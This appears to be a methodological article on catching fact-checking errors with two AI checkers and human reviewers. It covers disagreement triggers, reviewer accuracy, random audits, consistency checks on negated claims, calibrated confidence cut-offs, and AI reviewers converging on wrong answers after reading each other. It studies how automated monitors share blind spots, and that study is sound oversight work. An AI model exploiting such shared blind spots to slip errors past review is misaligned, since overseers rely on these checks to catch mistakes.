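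The five annotators were unanimous on only 352 of the 470 comments, and about 35 of the 47 apparent errors were among the 118 on which they disagreed. When they split three to two, one different annotator could have changed which answer counted as correct, so a single reviewer who corrects such an item may only be adding one more opinion.

A stronger model doesn't necessarily resolve these cases. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs and passed a proof only if all three did. This combined grade differed from the human grade on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then graded 40 of those without seeing the earlier grades. Its grade matched the combined grade on 18 and the human grade on 22.

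In its explanations, GPT-5.5 typically accepted the outline of the proof and based its verdict on one technical decision, such as whether a competitor may cite a classical theorem without proving it. That decision depends on marking conventions, so being better at mathematics doesn't settle it.

The grading scale caused other disputes. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and 6 was a pass. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. A model that judged such a proof mostly right, with a gap, had to round it down to 1 or up to a pass. Fact-checking has the same problem when a claim is roughly right but the only labels are "true" and "false".

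Reviewers often combine two versions when they aren't limited to choosing one. In *QuanReview* (2026), eight people resolved differences between human and model annotations of the same documents. They combined parts of both versions in 83% of the outcomes that a person decided. They could also mark a pair for further attention, but five people who reviewed the same pairs agreed no more than chance about which ones needed it. For a disputed claim, the useful outcome may likewise be a rewrite, such as replacing "halved the voyage" with "shortened the voyage by about 40%".

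### How accurate the reviewer has to be

The invented example assumed that the reviewer always judges correctly. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right about 80% of the disputed claims, whether they are true or false. The reviewer then catches 90 of the 112 false claims but also marks 126 of the 632 true claims as false, so the review introduces more errors than it removes. To remove more errors than the review introduces, the reviewer has to be right more than 85% of the time. In general, this break-even accuracy is 1 minus the yield.

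Ordinary reviewers may not reach that level. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. They were right 75% of the time on average, and 83% in a later round, when they had more practice. An AI rater with web search was right 88% of the time.

People were most useful on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least certain, measured by how consistently it gave the same verdict over up to 50 attempts. The AI rater was right on 60.5% of these sentences, while the majority verdict of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI rater's for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The sentences were selected based on one model's uncertainty rather than a disagreement between two models, but the reviewer's task is much the same.

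These people were not specialists, and many of the sentences were hard to check. A teacher who looks up the date of the Suez Canal's opening in a good encyclopaedia will do far better than 75%. The break-even figure matters most for claims that take real research or judgement.

### Whether to show the reviewer the verdicts

Jain and colleagues also tested what to show people who were checking the uncertain sentences. Without help, individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them the AI rater's search results and selected quotations, but not its verdict, raised this to 73.3%.

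The help improved people's accuracy only on sentences that the AI rater had judged correctly, where it rose from 71% to 79%. On sentences the rater had judged wrongly, people did about as well as they did without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear gain overall.

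One version gave people two analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This resembles giving a reviewer the explanations from two checkers that disagree. The analyses made no noticeable difference to how well people did, and they did significantly better with the evidence alone. So it seems better to give a reviewer the sources the checkers found than the arguments they made. The result may not fully carry over to checkers from different model families, because both analyses came from the same model.

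These effects also changed with practice. In the later round, the evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's verdict and confidence reduced it. A company that designs a review screen for new staff may have to change it as they improve.

Knowing that AI advisers disagree doesn't seem to help people much. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions before and after seeing the opinions of several AI advisers. When five advisers were almost evenly split, seeing their opinions didn't significantly change people's accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an adviser that combined two assessments, one based on an image and one on written attributes. People overrode its wrong advice 47% of the time when the two assessments conflicted and 31% when they agreed. But the adviser was wrong on only 16 items, and some of the difference appeared even when people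 couldn't see the conflict.

Another option is to hide the verdicts completely. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used data from ten earlier experiments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and judging news headlines. It simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI system decide separately, and a second person who has seen neither decision breaks any tie. It compared this with letting one person see the AI's advice before deciding.

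| When the person and the AI disagreed | Independent second person | Same person, after seeing the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final decision follows it | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong: final decision rejects it | 47% | 80% |

The independent procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate on average, mainly because the AI was right 77% of the time and people who had already made up their minds seldom changed them. The advantage could disappear with a less accurate AI.

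The 47% is a reason to be cautious about human review in general. When the AI was wrong, an independent person made the same mistake slightly more than half the time. People and models find some of the same cases difficult, so a reviewer's errors aren't independent of the checkers'.

These results favour having the reviewer judge a disputed claim from the sources before seeing either model's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also supports this, because it found that model suggestions swayed crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task. It left open whether specialists would be swayed less.

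### Time and cost

In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, people checked about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 to 15 in later ones. At 14 an hour, checking the 744 disputed claims in the invented example would take about 53 hours, or 28 minutes for each false claim among them. Checking all 10,000 claims at the same speed would take 86 minutes per false claim, while checking only the claims both models rejected would take about 6. A reviewer with limited time would therefore do better to start with those.

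Better accuracy takes more work because it usually requires several people per claim. When about six people with access to the evidence judged each uncertain sentence, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75% for one person. Using six readers per claim would increase the work from 53 hours to more than 300.

The number of disputes also depends on the task and the models. In Berger and colleagues' data, the person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The AI judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a set of riddles from many cultures, agreed on 92% of the answers they graded. The researchers estimate that native reviewers would need to check 100 to 115 answers when testing a new leading model and about 250 when testing a middling one. These estimates exclude the extra human review they recommend for the communities where the judges agreed least.

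The length of the queue doesn't measure quality. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) sensibly uses the disputes between two model configurations to plan the reviewers' work, but not to infer how many of the labels are wrong.

A reviewer with a long queue can start by reading perhaps 20 disputes and noting why the checkers differed. If most of the disputes come from rounding or an ambiguous instruction, changing the instruction and running the checkers again will take far less time than deciding each case. If most concern dates, names or quantities, the reviewer should look up the facts.

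## How to find the mistakes both models accept

A reviewer who reads only the disputed claims misses every false claim that both models accepted. In the example of 10,000 claims, both models accepted 8,753, of which 44 were false. Disagreement is used as a trigger so that the reviewer doesn't have to read all 8,753, so finding the 44, or at least estimating how many there are, requires a faster method.

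Asking the models about the opposite of each claim exposes some shared mistakes. Ranking the claims they agree on by risk can expose more, but this works well only with labelled claims of the same kind. A random audit finds hardly any of the mistakes, but it is the only one of these methods that shows, without assumptions about the models, how many mistakes remain.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

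Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, as in "The Suez Canal opened before 1868" and "The Suez Canal opened in 1868 or later." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and we can see this without knowing when the canal opened. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The researchers call the share of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor, because the rate of false agreement can't be lower.

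In an example with 100 pairs of claims, each containing one true and one false claim, both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. Because only one claim in each pair is true, these 6 pairs must contain a shared error, even if no answer key shows which claim is false. False agreement is therefore known to be at least 6% without an answer key.

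In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which the researchers call a flip. If both models flip on the Suez pair, they accept "before 1868" and reject "1868 or later". All four verdicts are wrong because the canal opened in 1869, but they would all have been right if it had opened in 1867. Software that has only the verdicts can't tell these two cases apart, so it can't identify the error.

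The same argument applies if one model accepts both claims and the other accepts only one. The first model's answers are inconsistent, but the claim both models accept could still be the true one.

The verdicts are therefore compatible with a wide range of rates of false agreement. Suppose that in another 85 of the 100 pairs, both models accept only the true claim. Then 95 pairs contain a claim that both models accept, and the rate could be anywhere from 6% to 95%.

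Adding more models doesn't solve this problem. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that agreement among AI agents can't by itself show whether they are right, however many agents there are. Some statistical methods estimate error rates from patterns of agreement, but they assume that the models err independently. Gorbett and colleagues used one to estimate an upper limit on false agreement. On the film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded the estimated limit for about two-thirds of the model pairs.

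### How much the contradiction check catches

Each cell in the table gives two figures for the false claims that both models accepted. The first is the share in which both models contradicted themselves, which is what the floor counts. The second is the share in which both flipped their verdicts, so neither contradicted itself.

| Source of the verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
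| Text outputs | 98% / 0% | 74% / 5% | 71% / 4% | 85% / 1% |
| Text outputs, stricter cut-off | 78% / 1% | 33% / 29% | 30% / 27% | 45% / 17% |
| Mass-mean probes | 77% / 1% | 5% / 73% | 21% / 47% | 34% / 26% |
| Logistic probes | 48% / 18% | 37% / 25% | 39% / 23% | 37% / 30% |

For text outputs, the floor caught 71% to 98% of the shared errors. Much of this came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes", since a model that accepts almost everything will accept both claims in a pair. With the stricter cut-off, which corrects for this tendency, the floor caught 30% to 78%. For the probes, it caught 5% to 77%.

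One model contradicting itself is a good reason for a reviewer to look a claim up, even without certainty. With the stricter cut-off, at least one model contradicted itself on 71% to 99% of the shared errors, so asking about opposites could expose far more of them than the floor includes.

However, models also contradict themselves about true claims, so when both accept a claim and its opposite, the check doesn't show which is false. Suppose both models do this on 2% of the 10,000 claims in the example, and equally often for true and false claims. The check then flags 200 claims, of which about 10 are false. That is a low yield for a reviewer who has to read all 200, but reading 200 randomly chosen claims the models agree on would turn up only one false claim.

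The floor is least informative for the models people would most want to use, those that seldom contradict themselves when given a claim and its opposite. Nearly all of their errors are flips, so a floor of zero may mean that two models share no errors or that they share only flips.

The opposites also have to be exact. "The canal opened in 1867" and "The canal opened in 1869" don't qualify, because both would be false if it had opened in 1868. Loose wording is also a problem, because a model could reasonably accept both "The canal halved the voyage" and "The canal did not halve the voyage" if the canal shortened it by about 40%. Only the Geometry of Truth pairs in the study were strict negations. The others came from templates, such as a "yes" and a "no" answer to the same question. Someone who has a model write the opposites should check a sample before using them.

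### Ranking the agreed claims by risk

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on both models' internal activations to detect shared errors among the claims that both probes accept. With mass-mean probes, its mean AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the dataset it was trained on. On datasets it had not seen, the mean was only 0.64 to 0.66, depending on the probe.

On the Geometry of Truth dataset, a reviewer who read the 10% of agreed claims that the detector ranked most suspect would find 78% of the false ones. If the detector were trained on the other datasets instead, the reviewer would find 38%. A detector trained this way was barely better than picking at random on TruthfulQA, where 40% of its top-ranked claims were false, compared with 36% of all agreed claims.

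In 67 of 428 combinations of model pair and dataset, a transferred detector ranked false claims as safer than true ones, which would have steered the reviewer away from the false claims.

The second model was also unnecessary for this task. A detector that used only the better model's activations did slightly better than one that used both models' activations. Ranking the claims by the models' logistic probes, which were trained only to tell true claims from false ones, did better still, with an AUROC of 0.90. The errors in this comparison came from mass-mean probes, which were less accurate, so the logistic probes were finding a weaker checker's mistakes. Someone looking for errors among the claims the models agree on should therefore probably run a stronger checker over them before trying to build a special detector.

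Another ranking uses the margin, which is how close the less certain of the two probes came to its cut-off. It needs no labelled claims beyond those used to train the probes, and its AUROC was 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes.

Most users can't read a model's activations, but some services report the probability of each word. Margins calculated from the text outputs gave an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.69 on three datasets, but only 0.53 on TruthfulQA. Sorting agreed claims by the models' confidence, least confident first, takes almost no extra work, so it may be worth trying. But a misconception that both models accept with high confidence will end up near the bottom of the reviewer's list.

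### Auditing a random sample

An audit estimates how many shared mistakes remain. The reviewer takes a random sample of the claims both models accepted, looks up each one without relying on the models, and counts the false ones.

If a share p of the agreed claims is false, the chance of drawing n claims and finding no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

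(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With no errors in 300 draws, the upper limit is about 1%. The reviewer needs about 600 draws without an error to lower it to 0.5%. One error in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

Many mistakes could remain even if an audit finds none. A limit of 1% would allow for 88 false claims among the 8,753 claims the models agreed on. With the actual 44, an audit of 300 claims would find one or two on average, and about one audit in five would find none. In the experiments on Gemini's answers, people checked 14 claims an hour. At that rate, 300 claims would take about 21 hours.

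The sample doesn't have to grow with the amount of text, so 300 draws give about the same limit on the error rate for 100,000 claims as for 10,000. This makes audits suitable for organisations that check claims continuously. A teacher with 40 claims in a handout should look up all of them.

Chang and Zhang show that the required sample doesn't grow with the number of models either. In their invented example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. The experts would need to read 192 of the other 800 papers to estimate how many good ones the AI reviewers missed to within 50 papers (5% of all submissions).

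They also compare this audit with adding a fourth AI reviewer. A fourth reviewer interchangeable with the others would find at most 30 more good papers on average. Under their assumptions, the audit would find at least 36 and also measure how many remain. However, the fourth reviewer might need much less of the experts' time, and the limit of 30 doesn't apply to a new kind of model.

### Measuring error correlation for one's own pair

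The same audit can help show how far two particular checkers share mistakes. The calculation needs all four combinations of verdicts on false claims:

| False claims | Second checker accepts | Second checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First checker accepts | a = 44 | b = 56 |
| First checker rejects | c = 56 | d = 344 |

The reviewer gets b and c from reading the disputed claims, and d from reading the claims that both checkers rejected. The audit supplies a. If 3 of 600 audited claims are false, that is 0.5%, or about 44 of the 8,753 agreed claims. The error correlation is then

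r = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

which gives (15,136 − 3,136) / 40,000, or 0.3.

This estimate is very imprecise because it depends on only three errors. Finding three in 600 claims is consistent with about 9 to 127 false claims among those the models agreed on. The correlation could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 0.55, and coverage from 86% down to 31%.

A user who mainly wants to know the correlation would do better to run both checkers on claims known to be false. With 400 such claims and checkers like those in the example, the 95% interval for the correlation would be about 0.19 to 0.41. Past corrections are a better source of false claims than invented errors, which may be easier to spot than the errors models make in real text.

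Even without an audit, the reviewer can estimate a minimum number of shared mistakes. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. Little overlap means that many animals escaped both. Chang and Zhang apply the same reasoning to AI reviewers. Here the "catches" are the false claims that each checker rejected, and the minimum is

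bc / d = 56 × 56 / 344 ≈ 9

This assumes that the second checker is at least as likely to catch a false claim the first caught as one the first missed. That is usually reasonable for language models. Gorbett and colleagues found positively correlated errors in all 498 combinations of model pair and dataset with mass-mean probes, and in 89% with logistic probes. But the minimum can be far too low, as it is here, because both checkers miss more false claims when their errors overlap more.

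An audit's results may not apply to text from another source. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers on a different model's answers can seriously distort the estimates, even if the judge's errors differ only moderately between the two. A company that audits claims written by one model should therefore repeat the audit when it switches to another writer, even if the checkers stay the same.

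### Trusting a verdict only above a tested confidence

Another approach is to send claims to a person based on confidence, whether or not the models agree. A model's reported confidence is unreliable, but the user can test it against human labels and set a cut-off. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a procedure with a statistical guarantee. Their judges decide which of two AI answers people would prefer:

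1. People label a sample of items. The main experiments used 500.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
3. Software starts with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999. Among the verdicts above it, the software counts those that differ from the human labels and calculates an upper limit on the true error rate.
4. It lowers the cut-off step by step as long as the upper limit stays within the user's chosen risk, and keeps the last cut-off that passes.
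5. On new items, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence reaches the cut-off. Otherwise the item goes to a stronger judge with its own cut-off.
6. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide.

Suppose the user accepts a 10% risk that a verdict will differ from the human label, and wants to be 90% certain that the true risk is no higher. At one cut-off, 4 of 100 verdicts differ. The upper limit on the risk, at 90% certainty, is 7.8%, so the cut-off passes. At the next cut-off, 15 of 200 differ (7.5%), but the upper limit is about 10.5%, so the software stops and keeps the earlier cut-off.

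In general, with α as the accepted risk and δ as the chance that calibration fails, the guarantee is

P(verdict matches the human label, given confidence above the cut-off) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. When there are several judges, each gets an equal share of δ, and the software calibrates each one only on the items that earlier judges passed on.

The procedure works with various measures of confidence, but a poor measure leaves more items without a verdict. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 was overconfident both in the probabilities it assigned to its verdicts and in its stated confidence. They got better results by showing the model examples of several annotators' past choices, asking it to predict each annotator's verdict, and averaging the probabilities.

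In one test on a set of summaries, the target was 90% agreement with people. A chain of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the method's guarantee. GPT-4 never met it when judging every item. But the chain gave a verdict on only 56% of the items, so a person would still have had to judge the other 44%.

Unlike a disagreement trigger, this procedure accounts for confident errors. If a judge is often confidently wrong about the labelled items, those errors raise the upper limit, and perhaps no cut-off will pass. A user can apply the same test to two checkers by treating "both accept" as the verdict and the lower of their confidences as the score. But a strict target needs many labels. As in a random audit, showing with 95% certainty that at most 1% of the accepted claims are false requires at least 299 labelled claims above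 the cut-off, with no errors among them.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee is about agreement with human labels. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, these labels were preferences, so a judge could satisfy the guarantee by choosing a false answer that people liked. For fact-checking, the labels would have to come from people who looked up each claim. If the labellers share a misconception with the models, the calibration will count a false acceptance as correct.

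The labelled items also have to be a random sample of the kind of items the system will judge later. Jung and colleagues tested one exception by calibrating the system on answers from some models and then having it judge answers from others. It still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but both sets of answers came from the same collection of conversations. A change of subject, such as from history to medicine, could have a larger effect.

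Later results with newer judges were less consistent. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reran the procedure with an improved measure of confidence and a chain of judges ending with gpt-oss-120b. The procedure should have met its target in at least 90% of runs. It did so on two of four datasets (94.8% and 92.7%), but not on the other two (79.2% and 51.6%). Chance variation in the test items can explain part of such a shortfall, but probably not all of the drop to 51.6%. Users should therefore set aside some labelled claims and check whether the cut-off works on them.

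The guarantee is also an average over everything the system accepts. A system could stay within a 5% error limit overall and still be wrong about a third of the claims on some small topic, if the labelled sample contains few claims on that topic.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adapts the idea to a task closer to fact-checking, in which the judge decides whether an answer is correct. If the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge tries again. If it is still too uncertain, the system flags the answer for human review. The researchers bound the probability of a wrong verdict, so the labels measure correctness rather than preference. They didn't have people review the flagged answers, so their results don't show how well people would resolve them.

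### Keeping the verdicts separate

Letting the checkers read each other's reasons before they decide risks making them agree more often without being right more often, though one might point out something the other missed.

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues studied AI reviews of scientific papers in a paper of 3 December 2026. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), they had eight models from different families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. After the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

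The eight models' reviews also all missed the same 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The eight-model panel agreed with independent human ratings only about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would.

In a separate experiment, nine AI systems decided whether to accept each paper. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Newsroom America reports that in one case, all nine recommended accepting a rejected paper after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejecting it after reading the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences presumably relied on them to make their decisions.

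These results concern judgements of paper quality, where experts often disagree and there is no answer key. A date or a quotation is easier to verify, and a checker that reads another's reasons might follow a link to the right source and correct itself. The study therefore doesn't rule out that discussion could improve fact-checking.

Human reviewers' ratings can converge too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an analysis of reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, after authors had replied to the reviewers. Among the reviews examined closely, reviewers raised 63% of the ratings that were below a paper's average and 20% of those above it. Some reviewers may have moved towards their colleagues' ratings, but the authors' replies could also have persuaded them.

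Convergence would make a disagreement trigger miss more false claims. In the example of 10,000 claims, suppose the second checker sees the first one's verdict and adopts it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, whether or not the first is right. The number of disputes falls from 744 to 372. The second checker makes as many mistakes as before, because it corrects some of its own and copies as many from the first, but the number of false claims that both accept rises from 44 to 72.

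If the user wants the checkers to discuss a claim, the software should first save each checker's verdict and use those verdicts to decide whether the claim needs human review. The reviewer can then use the discussion to find sources, but it can't remove a claim from the review list.
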